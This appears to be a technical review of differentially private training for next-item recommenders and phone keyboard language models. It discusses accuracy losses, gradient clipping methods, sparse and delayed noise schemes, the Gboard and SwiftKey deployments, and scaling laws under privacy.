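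*gSASRec* provides full-catalogue results for MovieLens-1M with the same 6,040 users and 3,416 films. Without privacy, SASRec reached an NDCG@10 of 13.1% with its original loss function and 16.9% with a softmax loss. The softmax result is the closer comparison because Ding and colleagues also used a softmax over all items. The private transformer with Re-Attention reached about 35% of that score at ε = 5 and 50% at ε = 10, while the plain transformer reached 27% and 47%.

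These percentages are rough because the two studies used different model sizes and training settings. Published scores for SASRec also vary widely. In *Architecture is All You Need* (2025), a replicated SASRec reached a HIT@10 of only 12.9% on MovieLens data with full ranking, although its training used fewer of each user's actions as targets. On these scores alone, the private model at ε = 10 would beat that non-private one. The stronger baseline is more informative because a developer who can train without privacy would choose the better method.

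In non-private tests in *Keeping the Index Open* (2026), a carefully tuned GRU recommender found the true film in its top 20 in 36.9% of cases, compared with 38.9% for SASRec, a transformer. That is 95% of SASRec's score, whereas the GRU in the private benchmark reached only 37% of the plain transformer's HIT@10 at ε = 10. Ding and colleagues take the transformer's large lead over the GRU and LSTM in that benchmark as confirmation of its general strength on sequences, but the non-private results cast doubt on this interpretation. Either recurrent networks tolerate DP-SGD's noise much worse than transformers do, or something in the private set-up lowered their scores.

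Scores on Amazon data are normally low even without privacy. *RaSeRec* (2024) reports full-ranking HIT@10 scores for SASRec on three other Amazon categories: 6.3% for beauty products, 3.4% for sports goods and 2.7% for clothing. The private result of 3.0% on games therefore does not necessarily mean a greater relative loss than on MovieLens. The scores vary too much between categories to be used to estimate the loss on games.

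One weakness of MovieLens as behaviour data is that people may rate films in a different order from how they watched them, as *gSASRec* points out. The task is therefore to predict which film someone will rate next, rather than watch next.

A newer result looks much better but deserves little weight. *Privacy Preserving Recommender Systems Balancing Personalization with Privacy* (2026) reports that the NDCG@10 of a GRU recommender fell only from 0.039 to 0.037 at ε = 5, but the customers in the data are synthetic and the non-private score was already very low. In the same experiments, DP-SGD reportedly raised the Precision@10 of a simpler model from 0.105 to 0.175. The paper suggests that smoother gradients caused the increase, but a badly tuned baseline or a fault in the evaluation is a more likely explanation for a gain of two thirds.

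### Sharing the embedding table

Sharing the input and output embeddings had a larger effect on MovieLens than Re-Attention did. It raised the transformer's HIT@10 from 4.47% to 8.69% at ε = 5, and from 5.39% to 14.82% at ε = 10. On Amazon the improvement was much smaller, from 2.36% to 2.47% at ε = 5 and from 2.47% to 2.83% at ε = 10.

The version with a shared table may do better because it has fewer parameters. A separate output table for MovieLens adds 3,416 × 64, or about 219,000, parameters, and each receives noise. To check this, Ding and colleagues also trained a model with separate tables but half as many numbers per item, which has about as many parameters as the shared version. On MovieLens at ε = 5, the shared version still did better across a range of batch sizes and learning rates.

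Their explanation is that sharing builds in the fact that an item is the same whether it appears in the history or as a candidate. With separate tables, the model has to learn this from noisy gradients. Sharing also lets the output-side gradients improve the vectors that represent items in the history. That should help items with few input-side gradients, which is consistent with the results on MovieLens. On Amazon, most items also rarely appear as the true next item, so there is less signal to share.

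Tied embeddings complicate the clipping step, since one row receives gradients by two routes, and Ding and colleagues' Phantom Clipping handles this efficiently.

### DP-SGD against local noise

Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, studied popular and rare items directly. None of their four recommenders uses the order of a person's actions:

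- SVD learns a vector for each user and item and predicts ratings from them.
- BPR learns similar vectors, but trains them to rank chosen items above others.
- NCF, or neural collaborative filtering, feeds such vectors into a small neural network.
- The VAE, or variational autoencoder, compresses a person's choices into a short random code and reconstructs them from it.

The data were MovieLens-1M and Yelp reviews of businesses in Arizona. After filtering, people had rated 4.22% of possible user–film pairs but only 0.24% of user–business pairs. The researchers compared DP-SGD with a local method that randomises each person's choices before training. They tuned each combination of model, dataset and method, and averaged the results of two to six runs.

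| Model | NDCG@10 with DP-SGD | Where local noise did better |
|---|---|---|
| NCF | Within 10% of non-private at ε ≈ 1; about 0.6 on MovieLens even at ε ≈ 0.1 | – |
| BPR | About 0.4 on both datasets for ε from 1 to 10 | Yelp |
| SVD | Larger losses than NCF | Both datasets |
| VAE | Most sensitive to privacy; poor on Yelp even without it | MovieLens |

These scores are not comparable with the next-item results above, partly because each person had several correct test items. The privacy guarantee is also weaker, because it covers only a single interaction. SVD, BPR and NCF would be poorly suited to user-level privacy, since all three store a vector for each user.

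Accuracy with DP-SGD fell markedly for most models as ε decreased, while accuracy with local noise changed much less. Parsarad and Wagner warn that the same ε may not give the same protection under the two methods, so these results do not show that local noise is the better choice under strict privacy.

The paper's description of the local method also seems inconsistent. At ε = 1, the method keeps each true choice with probability 0.73 and, under a second formula, adds each item the person did not choose with probability 0.27. For an average MovieLens user, that would mean about 100 true films among more than 800 false ones. But the paper also states that the method perturbs only positive feedback. If it adds no false items, every item in the altered data is real, and the method does not satisfy local differential privacy at any ε. It would also keep at least half of each person's true choices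 however small ε became, which could explain the flat accuracy curves.

*SecEmb* (2025) offers a clearer comparison, again with models that ignore order. Users compute gradients on their own devices, and a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum. That sum needs only as much noise as a single user would add under local privacy. Under local privacy, each of B users adds that much, so the noise in the sum is √B times as large, or about 22 times with 500 users. A matrix-factorisation model similar to SVD performed over 57% better with noise on the sum than with local noise on MovieLens-1M for ε below 1.5, and over 47% better on Yelp for ε below 13.

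The two studies differ on which models tolerate noise best. In *SecEmb*, matrix factorisation lost at most 2% of its accuracy at ε = 2 and above, which the paper attributes to the model's small number of parameters. Parsarad and Wagner found that NCF lost less than the two matrix-factorisation models, although all three used short vectors of five to eight numbers in their factorisation parts. The number of parameters alone evidently does not determine the loss.

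### Popular and rare items

Parsarad and Wagner called the most frequently rated 20% of items popular and the rest unpopular. NDCG for unpopular items was low and hardly changed with ε, under both DP-SGD and local noise. Nearly all the accuracy the models regained as ε rose came from popular items.

In these experiments, DP-SGD narrowed the accuracy gap between popular and rare items mainly by making predictions of popular items worse. This does not contradict the argument that noise harms rare items most, because a model that seldom predicts rare items correctly without privacy has little accuracy to lose on them. The effective-noise formula describes how hard a rare item is to learn, and much of that difficulty exists before noise is added.

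DP-SGD also changed how popular the recommended items were. Popularity lift measures how much more popular recommended items are than those in people's own histories. If the films in a person's history have an average audience of 20% of users and the recommended films have 30%, the lift is 0.5. Under strict privacy, DP-SGD often produced a negative lift, meaning that it recommended less popular items than people usually choose. As ε rose, the lift generally became positive again. Local noise left the lift close to the non-private level.

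Parsarad and Wagner attribute the increased exposure of rare items mostly to lost accuracy, because a model that can no longer distinguish frequent items from infrequent ones spreads its recommendations more evenly. The added exposure might look fairer for the sellers of rare items, but the model did not get better at recommending those items to the people who wanted them.

With DP-SGD at ε ≈ 1, NCF lost less than 10% of its accuracy, measured by NDCG, but its recommendations covered a much smaller part of the catalogue than before. On Yelp, they also matched the mix of business types in people's histories far worse than any other model's did, especially for users with unusual tastes. Parsarad and Wagner think that NCF kept its high NDCG by concentrating on popular items. A developer who looked only at NDCG would miss that many products had disappeared from the recommendations.

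## What DP-SGD costs in time and memory

DP-SGD has to measure the length of every example's gradient and add noise to every parameter. With efficient clipping methods, the measurement adds little time or memory for most behaviour models. Adding the noise still takes a lot of computation for models with very large embedding tables, where it can make training hundreds of times slower.

### Storing one gradient per example

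Ordinary training adds gradients together as it computes them and stores only the total. DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient before adding it, so the simplest implementation stores a separate gradient for every example in the batch. Google's ad model, which does not process sequences, has 78 million parameters, so one gradient takes 312 MB at four bytes per number. A batch of 32 needs 10 GB, a batch of 64 needs 20 GB, and the batches of 65,536 in the final experiments would need 20 TB.

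Denison and colleagues tried this on an Nvidia P100, a graphics processor (GPU) with at most 16 GB of memory. A batch of 32 fitted, but their throughput table shows training running out of memory at 64. Their text, however, gives 64 as the largest workable batch. The 20 GB estimate agrees with the table.

Separate gradients also slow the GPU down. *FlashDP* (2025), which presents a system for training large language models privately, attributes the slowdown to frequent memory swaps and the loss of optimisations that merge several operations into one.

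### Ghost clipping

Clipping requires only the length of each gradient, and ghost clipping computes that length without storing the gradient:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards, and compute the length ℓ of each example's gradient from quantities that this pass already produces.
2. Multiply each example's loss by C/ℓ if ℓ is greater than C, and by 1 otherwise.
3. Run backwards again on the sum of the weighted losses. Weighting a loss scales its gradient by the same factor, so the result is the sum of the clipped gradients.
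4. Add noise as usual.

The update is the same as in plain DP-SGD, and so is the privacy guarantee.

For an embedding table, the length in the first step has a simple formula. Suppose a history has L events, and the table has M rows of d numbers. Let a be an L × M matrix whose i-th row has a 1 in the column of the i-th item and zeros elsewhere (a one-hot encoding). Let g be an L × d matrix whose i-th row is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that the table supplied for event i. The table's own gradient is aᵀg, which adds each row of g to the row of the corresponding item. Its squared length is

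‖aᵀg‖² = tr(gᵀaaᵀg) = tr(aaᵀggᵀ) = ⟨aaᵀ, ggᵀ⟩,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. An entry of aaᵀ is 1 if two events involve the same item and 0 otherwise. The matching entry of ggᵀ is the dot product of the two events' gradients.

For example, Ana buys a gas canister, a stove and another gas canister, and each item has two numbers in the table:

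| Event | Item | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gas canister | (1, 2) |
| 2 | Stove | (2, 0) |
| 3 | Gas canister | (1, −1) |

The two matrices are

aaᵀ = [1 0 1; 0 1 0; 1 0 1] and ggᵀ = [5 2 −1; 2 4 2; −1 2 2],

with semicolons separating the rows. Their inner product is 5 − 1 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 9, so the gradient has length 3. A direct calculation gives the same answer. The canister's row receives (1, 2) + (1, −1) = (2, 1), the stove's row receives (2, 0), and their squared lengths are 5 and 4.

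Adding the squared lengths of the three events' gradients would give 11, because this sum ignores the repeated item. Here, using it would only clip the gradient too much. If the two canister gradients pointed the same way, the sum would underestimate the length, and Ana's influence could exceed C.

The matrices are L × L, so their size does not depend on the number of items. The average history in the Amazon games data has nine reviews, so two matrices of 81 entries each replace a gradient of 444,800 numbers. The same formula works for other weight matrices, with the layer's inputs in place of the one-hot rows.

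Denison and colleagues measured training steps per second on one GPU. Their plain DP-SGD already used compilation, which makes it faster than a basic implementation.

| Batch size | No privacy | Plain DP-SGD | Ghost clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 62.7 | 7.5 | 28.6 |
| 64 | 63.9 | Out of memory | 28.1 |
| 256 | 41.6 | Out of memory | 27.5 |
| 1,024 | 14.2 | Out of memory | 14.1 |
| 65,536 | 2.9 | Out of memory | 2.6 |
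| 524,288 | 0.96 | Out of memory | 0.80 |

Ghost clipping ran at less than half the non-private speed with batches of 32 but nearly matched it with batches of 1,024. Each step took about 36 milliseconds at every batch size from 32 to 256, which suggests that most of the extra time per step did not depend on batch size. Private training normally uses large batches, so the results for 1,024 and above are more relevant.

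### Phantom Clipping for tied embeddings

Ghost clipping assumes that the model uses each layer once per pass. Models with tied embeddings break this assumption because they use the same table for input and output. Phantom Clipping, from Ding and colleagues, extends ghost clipping to this case.

Let H be the M × d gradient that the table receives from scoring. The full gradient is aᵀg + H, and its squared length is

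‖aᵀg + H‖² = ⟨aaᵀ, ggᵀ⟩ + ‖H‖² + 2⟨g, aH⟩.

The last term uses the identity ⟨aᵀg, H⟩ = ⟨g, aH⟩. The matrix aH contains only the rows of H for items in the history, so it is L × d. Ding and colleagues print the first term as ⟨aaᵀ, ggᵀ⟩², but the square is a mistake because ⟨aaᵀ, ggᵀ⟩ is already a squared length.

Suppose the shop in the example also sells tents and head torches. The model gives each of the four products a probability of 0.25, the true next item is a tent, and the network's vector for the history is h = (4, 0). The tent's row of H is (0.25 − 1)·h = (−3, 0), and each other row is 0.25·h = (1, 0). Then ‖H‖² = 12 and ⟨g, aH⟩ = 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the squared length is 9 + 12 + 8 = 29. Adding the two gradients row by row gives (3, 1), (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (1, 0), whose squared lengths also sum to 29.

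Treating the two uses as separate layers would give 21, which is too low and would break the privacy guarantee. The formula with the extra square would give 101, which would shrink the gradient almost twice as much as necessary.

H is as large as the table, so storing it for every example would bring back the original memory problem. Storing H is unnecessary with a softmax because, for one prediction, H is the outer product of a list of M probability errors and the vector h. Its squared length is therefore the product of their squared lengths, which in the example is 0.75 × 16 = 12.

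On small transformers and a 16 GB GPU, Phantom Clipping allowed batches up to 450 times larger than ghost clipping did and trained up to 100 times faster. It reached 68% of the speed of non-private training.

The comparison with ghost clipping overstates the new method's advantage. The ghost clipping software treated the output table as a general layer and, by Ding and colleagues' estimate, needed memory proportional to M² per example. With 6,950 products, that is 48 million numbers, or 193 MB. The output table itself had only about 222,000 numbers, because the researchers halved the embedding size to compensate for using separate tables. Storing the table's gradient directly would therefore have taken far less memory. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a refined version of ghost clipping could match their method's memory use, although it would still not support tied embeddings. The 0.68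 figure is more useful to a developer because it compares private training with ordinary training. It applies to small models, in which the embedding table accounts for most of the resource use.

### Noise on every row

Fast clipping doesn't reduce the time or memory needed to add noise. In ordinary training, a batch changes only the embedding rows of the items it contains, unless the model also scores the whole catalogue. DP-SGD adds noise to every row, so each step updates the entire table.

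*LazyDP* (Lim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) measured how much DP-SGD slows the training of DLRM, a click-prediction model from Meta that does not process sequences. The version tested takes up 96 GB, nearly all of it in 26 embedding tables, and one batch uses about 0.03% of the rows. With batches of 1,024 to 4,096, DP-SGD was 166 to 375 times slower than ordinary training, even with ghost clipping. On a 96 MB version of the model, ghost clipping was 1.5 times as fast as an older two-pass method. At 96 GB, the difference was below 0.3%, because generating the noise and adding it to the tables took most of the time.

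Better code could not remove this overhead. Lim and colleagues had already made the update stage about eight times faster than standard software, with the noise generator running at 81% of the processor's maximum speed and the table update using 85.5% of the available memory bandwidth. In distributed training, machines must also send the noise to one another, which *EANA* (2022) identifies as a large communication overhead.

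*EANA* saves time and memory by adding noise only to the rows that a batch uses. But then a row that never changes reveals that nobody in the data has that item. If Ana is the only buyer of an obscure medical product, a change in its row reveals that someone bought it. Noise on unused rows hides this, so a method that leaves some rows without noise must choose those rows privately.

### Choosing rows privately

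*Sparsity-Preserving Differentially Private Training of Large Embedding Models* presents two ways to make that choice. DP-FEST selects rows once, before training:

1. Count how often each item appears.
2. Add random noise to every count, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve).
3. Keep the k items with the highest noisy counts.
4. Run DP-SGD with only those items' rows, and add no noise to the others.

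The experiments set aside ε = 0.01 of the total privacy budget for the selection. If public data show which items are common, the selection uses none of the budget. The calculation assumes that one person changes only one count per feature, by at most 1. One behaviour sequence changes many counts, so user-level privacy would need more noise or a cap on contributions.

DP-AdaFEST selects rows again for each batch:

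1. For each example, mark the rows in which its gradient is not zero.
2. Clip each example's list of marks to length C₁, add up the lists and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁C₁.
3. Keep the rows whose noisy total reaches a threshold τ.
4. Set the gradients of all other rows to zero.
5. Clip and sum the remaining gradients, and add noise with multiplier σ₂ to the surviving rows only.

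Each step releases two noisy results, which together cost as much privacy as one result with noise multiplier

σ = (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)^(−1/2).

Accuracy was best when σ₁ was five or ten times as large as σ₂. At a ratio of five, σ₂ is only 2% larger than σ, so choosing the rows privately adds little noise to the gradient. However, a larger σ₁ lets more empty rows pass the threshold by chance.

Suppose a shop has a million items, each training example contains one item, and C₁ = 1, σ₁ = 5 and τ = 20. An item that nobody in the batch bought passes only if its noise is at least four standard deviations above zero, so about 30 such items pass per batch. An item with 50 buyers in the batch almost always passes, while one with five passes about once in 700 batches.

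Drawing a random number for each of the million rows would be slow. The paper therefore uses a geometric distribution to sample the gaps between the empty rows that pass. The work then grows with the number of selected rows instead of the size of the table.

On about 45 million Criteo ad examples, DP-AdaFEST made the embedding gradient more than 500,000 times smaller than in DP-SGD and lowered the AUC by less than 0.005. Preselecting rows with DP-FEST and then filtering them with DP-AdaFEST increased the reduction to more than a million times. On a 24-day ad log processed in date order, DP-AdaFEST reduced the gradient more than twice as much as DP-FEST at the same accuracy, because it can adapt when different items become common.

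With reductions this large, the models can have updated very little of their embedding tables. Even if a table had 78 million numbers, a 500,000-fold reduction would leave about 160 of them to update in an average step. An ad-click predictor can apparently tolerate this because it also has 13 numerical features and many categories with only a few common values. But a next-item recommender has to learn an embedding for each product. The average Amazon game would have fewer than three buyers in a batch of 2,048, so most games would rarely pass a threshold like the one above. Under user-level privacy, clipping the marks makes this worse, because with C₁ = 1 a user with nine items adds only a third of a mark to each. I expect the largest loss of accuracy on rare items, which the ad results do not measure.

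Gradient size also overstates the gain in speed. In a simulation of a single embedding layer, the time for ordinary DP-SGD rose almost in proportion to the number of rows, while the time for sparse updates barely changed:

| Rows in the table | Speed-up from sparse updates |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 times |
| 1 million | 21 times |
| 10 million | 177 times |

The paper estimates a speed-up of 20 to 40 times for its Criteo models, based on 1.7 million rows. But the vocabulary sizes it lists for the 26 features add up to only about 339,000 rows, and the simulation suggests a speed-up of about eight times at that size. Neither estimate includes the rest of the network.

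### Delaying the noise

LazyDP keeps the noise on every row but adds it later. If a row goes unused for several steps, it makes no difference to training when its noise arrives, provided that it arrives before the model next reads the row. LazyDP uses this fact as follows:

1. Look one batch ahead to find the rows that the model will read next.
2. For each of these rows, look up the step at which it last received noise, and count the n steps since then.
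3. Draw one Gaussian value per coordinate with n times the usual variance. The sum of n independent draws has exactly this distribution.
4. Add the result to the row.

Suppose the model uses the head torch's row in steps 4 and 7. LazyDP does not update the row in steps 1 and 2, then adds three steps' worth of noise at the end of step 3. Every row must also receive its outstanding noise before the company releases the model.

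LazyDP trained the 96 GB model 85 to 155 times faster than DP-SGD with ghost clipping, and was 1.96 to 2.42 times slower than non-private training. Most of the gain came from combining the noise draws. When LazyDP delayed the noise but still drew each value separately, it was 97 to 218 times slower than non-private training. The record of when each row last received noise took 751 MB, less than 1% of the model's size.

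LazyDP's final model has the same distribution as one from ordinary DP-SGD, so its accuracy should not suffer. However, the privacy guarantee holds only if an attacker sees just the final model. During training, some rows still lack their noise, and someone who saw an intermediate version could tell which items the recent batches contained, so LazyDP is unsuitable when an untrusted server receives the updates.

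The published algorithm also uses plain SGD, in which each noise draw only moves the row. Adam rescales every update based on past gradients, so one combined draw would not give the same result as separate draws.

LazyDP and DP-AdaFEST both depend on most rows being idle in each step. A next-item recommender with tied embeddings and a full softmax reads every row to score the candidates, so every row receives a gradient. LazyDP therefore saves nothing by delaying the noise, and DP-AdaFEST marks the whole table. However, ordinary training already updates every row in such a model, so dense noise adds less relative overhead. To benefit from sparse updates, a developer could score only a sample of the items or use a separate input table, but Ding and colleagues found that separate tables reduced accuracy.

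### Storing correlated noise

Correlated noise, which DP-FTRL and related methods use to cancel part of the earlier noise, also requires more memory. Each new noise vector depends on several previous ones, which must be stored, and each is as large as the model. In *Cocoon*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of DLRM between 1 GB and 4 GB on one 24 GB GPU. When the stored noise did not fit on the GPU, training was 2.03 to 8.62 times slower than with independent noise if each vector depended on the previous seven, and 6.28 to 14.49 times slower if it depended on the previous fifteen.

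Before training begins, Cocoon computes the noise for rarely used rows and stores only the total that each row should receive between two uses. LazyDP's single draw would not work here because the noise values are not independent. Frequently used rows get their noise during training because there is little to merge. In the Criteo data, treating 7% of the rows this way cut the stored noise by a factor of 2.3.

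For large embedding tables, Cocoon trained 2.33 to 10.82 times faster than the better of two simpler ways of handling the stored noise. It needs every batch to be determined in advance, which the developer can do by fixing the random seed. Like LazyDP, its method for embedding tables protects only against attackers who see the final model. *DP-λCGD* (2026) avoids storing past noise by correlating each step's noise only with the previous step's, which it regenerates when needed.

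### Larger batches, more epochs and retuning

Private training would usually need more computation than ordinary training even if each step were as fast, because it uses larger batches and more epochs. A large batch can still fit in limited memory if the developer processes it in parts, sums the clipped gradients, and then adds noise once. Adding noise once per large batch also reduces the computation spent on dense noise per example.

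With its 150 epochs and batches of 65,536, the final click model in the ad study processed 30 times as many examples as the non-private model. The difference in training time was probably much smaller:

| | Non-private | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | About 156,000 | About 73,000 |
| Measured steps per second | 14.2 | 2.6 |
| Estimated time on one GPU | 3.1 hours | 7.8 hours |

These estimates assume about 32 million training examples and the speeds measured above. Private training takes only 2.5 times as long because the GPU processes about 172,000 examples per second with large batches, instead of 14,500. A model that already uses its hardware fully would not get this speedup, so its training time would rise nearly 30-fold.

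Retuning can take more GPU time than the final run. For each of the seven values of ε, Denison and colleagues tried four clipping norms and three microbatch sizes, which makes 84 runs. At the estimated speed, these would take about 27 days on one GPU, not counting repeats. Ding and colleagues tried 25 combinations of batch size and learning rate for each method.

Faster methods can require more tuning. DP-AdaFEST needs a threshold, a clipping norm for the marks and a ratio between the two noise levels. The Criteo experiments had seven candidate thresholds and three candidate clipping norms, which gives 21 combinations before the noise ratio changes. A developer who trains only one model may spend much of the time saved per step finding these settings.

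## Keyboard models trained on millions of users

A phone keyboard predicts the next word much as a recommender predicts the next purchase. Keyboard models are also the best evidence that private training is possible with very little loss of accuracy. They have an advantage over most recommenders because millions of people supply the data and developers can first train the models on public text.

### An early result on Reddit posts

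*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) describes training an LSTM with 1.35 million parameters on posts by 763,430 Reddit users. Each user contributed 1,600 tokens (words or punctuation marks). The model's first guess for the next word was correct 17.62% of the time without differential privacy, and 17.49% of the time with user-level differential privacy at ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹.

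The main drawback of private training was that it needed about 5,000 users per step instead of 100, and roughly 60 times as much computation in total. The researchers avoided most of that computation by estimating the accuracy. They trained with 100 users per step, added only as much noise to the average as 5,000 users would have required, and calculated ε for the larger batch. To check this estimate, they trained another model with 1,250 users per step and found almost the same accuracy throughout training.

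With 100 million users and the same batch size and noise, ε would fall to 1.2 at the same estimated accuracy. With only the Reddit users, lowering ε to 2.0 reduced accuracy to 16.33%.

McMahan and colleagues also tested whether noise pushes predictions towards common words. They saw little change until the noise was strong enough to damage overall accuracy. But their data contained about 120,000 tokens for each of the 10,000 words in the vocabulary, whereas the Amazon games data has 19 reviews per product. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how noise would affect predictions for rare products.

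### Microsoft's SwiftKey

Abouelenin and colleagues measured the loss directly for Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard. They trained a small transformer on web pages and Twitter posts, then fine-tuned it on typing data with ε = 14 and δ = 10⁻⁸. The four-layer model has a vocabulary of 20,000 words and takes up about 6 MB, so it can run on a phone.

The table shows next-word accuracy on 50,000 held-out sentences:

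| Model | Users in the typing data | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 1.9 million | 28.70% | 27.44% |
| 12 layers | 1.9 million | 30.03% | 28.56% |
| 4 layers | 6.8 million | 28.64% | 28.46% |

For the four-layer model, the gap between the private and non-private models fell from 1.26 percentage points to 0.18 with the larger dataset, entirely because the private model improved. This would be expected if noise was the main obstacle, since more users allow less noise at the same ε and batch size. However, the general text also grew from 172 million sentences to 479 million, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the extra users. The stated ε also does not hold for the heaviest typists, because of the sampling scheme described earlier.

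Next-word accuracy had little effect on typing accuracy, which also depends on the keyboard's other parts. In a simulation on the same sentences, typing accuracy fell from 81.66% to 81.47% with the smaller dataset and rose from 81.66% to 81.82% with the larger one.

In a two-week live test, the new transformer barely improved on SwiftKey's existing GRU. Among the newest users, the edit rate (one minus typing accuracy) fell from 7.34% to 7.21%. In every other group, the two models were within 0.02 percentage points of each other. Abouelenin and colleagues explain that SwiftKey also has a personal model of each user's habits, which soon outweighs improvements in the shared model. Microsoft trained both models with differential privacy, so the live test does not measure how much differential privacy reduces accuracy.

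Differential privacy also let Microsoft train on more recent typing data. Privacy rules had restricted its earlier GRUs to data from 2018 or before. A company under similar rules may have to choose between a private model trained on recent data and a non-private model trained on old data.

### Google's Gboard

Google trains models for its keyboard, Gboard, by federated learning. Phones download the current model, compute an update from what their owners typed, and send it to a server, which combines it with updates from other phones. Phones take part only when they are charging and on a suitable network, so Google cannot sample them at random. It therefore uses DP-FTRL instead of DP-SGD.

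Google states its guarantees in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which describes the privacy loss with a single number, ρ. A smaller ρ means stronger privacy. One noisy sum with noise multiplier σ has ρ = 1/(2σ²), and the ρ values of successive releases add up.

Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) announced a Spanish next-word model with ρ = 0.81, which corresponds to an ε a little below 9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. To Google's knowledge, this was the first production neural network trained directly on user data to be announced with a formal DP guarantee.

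*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports on more than twenty later models. These are small LSTM-type networks with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. The main runs used at least 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7. The privacy unit is a device, which is the same as a user only for people with one device.

The table shows live results for some of the next-word models. The changes are relative to whichever model Google had deployed before. An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences.

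| Language | Estimated devices | Previous model | Suggestions accepted | Accuracy | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | N-gram | +3.99% | +7.82% | 1.86 |
| German (Germany) | 3.24 million | N-gram | +8.28% | +12.49% | 0.48 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 million | Private network, ρ = 0.81 | +0.29% | +0.48% | 0.35 |
| English (India) | 7.72 million | Non-private network | +0.19% | +0.40% | 1.14 |
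| English (US) | 13 million | Non-private network | −0.39% | +0.11% | 1.31 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | Non-private network | +0.18% | +0.29% | 0.45 |

The large gains in the first two rows come from replacing n-gram models with neural networks. In the last three rows, which are more informative about privacy, the private models performed about as well as the non-private ones. But the new models were also pretrained on public web text, so this comparison may understate how much privacy reduces performance.

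Population size determines how often each phone has to take part. With 6,500 phones per round, a population of one million has all been used once after about 153 rounds, so a run of 3,000 rounds would use each phone about 20 times. A population of 16.6 million lasts about 2,550 rounds. In Portugal, some phones took part up to eight times in only 530 rounds, which led to the weakest guarantee in the table. In Brazil, no phone took part more than three times in 3,600 rounds.

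Better scheduling can also strengthen the privacy guarantee. Google later trained another US English model to similar accuracy with a ρ of 0.25 instead of 1.31. Phones had to wait 144 hours between contributions instead of 48, and training took 1,360 rounds instead of 2,800. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) also credit changes to pre-training.

Pre-training on public web pages generally saved Xu and colleagues about 1,000 training rounds. It also changed the best design for the embedding table. Ding and colleagues found that sharing one embedding table between input and output helped a recommender trained from scratch, but Xu and colleagues found pre-trained models with shared tables hard to fine-tune, so they used separate tables.

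### Gboard since 2023

By 2023, all of Gboard's next-word neural networks had formal differential privacy guarantees, and Google required differential privacy for any new neural language model launched in the keyboard. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes how Google has since used differential privacy to discover words missing from the keyboard's dictionary. A shop does not have this problem, because it already knows which products it sells.

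The largest recent change is the move of training from phones to secure servers. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor that can prove what code they are running. Each phone uploads encrypted typing data, and only programs listed in a public log can decrypt it. Outsiders can inspect those programs to check how they add noise.

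This system reaches more people because phones do much less work to upload data than to compute model updates. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million devices over 38 days, 24% of those available. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

Because the server holds all the uploads before training starts, it can also space each phone's contributions as far apart as possible. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, this changed the schedule as follows:

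| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most contributions from one device | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The new system also fits its pattern of correlated noise to the schedule, using a method from *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024).

In a live test with 3.5 million devices per group, an English model with ρ = 0.215 matched the production model (ρ = 0.641) on typing speed and on how often people changed words. Training took three weeks instead of two months. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, these ρ values correspond to ε of about 4.1 and 7.5, so the threefold drop in ρ is less than a twofold drop in ε. The production model was also private, so the test shows progress between private systems but doesn't measure how much utility is still lost to privacy.

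### Trading people, computation and ε

Scaling laws predict how a model's error changes with its size, its data and its training computation. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended these laws to private training. They trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, using 18 levels of noise.

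Their analysis uses the noise-batch ratio, σ/B, which is the noise in the averaged gradient when C = 1. They assume that two runs with the same model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio reach about the same error, so they could train at one batch size and calculate ε for others. Results from Gboard support this assumption. Xu and colleagues compared training with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54 to training with 6,500 phones per round and a multiplier of 7, which gives almost the same ratio, and found similar final accuracy.

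McKenna and colleagues found that extra data, computation or privacy budget helps much less alone than in combination. The earlier example of a shop that trains for 1,000 steps at ε ≈ 1.6 shows why. The noise multipliers below come from the same approximate formula:

| Customers | Average batch | σ | σ/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 7.7 | 0.00077 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.00044 |
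| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.00010 |

Increasing the batch size tenfold cuts the noise-batch ratio by less than a quarter, because each customer then takes part more often. Increasing the number of customers tenfold cuts it by a little more than half, though the formula overstates this gain when σ is low. Increasing both tenfold cuts the ratio to a tenth. A company that gains customers therefore also needs a larger batch size, and so more computation, to get the full benefit.

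Private training also favours much smaller models. For a dataset of 100 million people and 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. At ε = 1, the error almost stopped falling beyond about 10²⁰ operations, at which point the best model had 114 million parameters. Non-private models keep improving with more computation.

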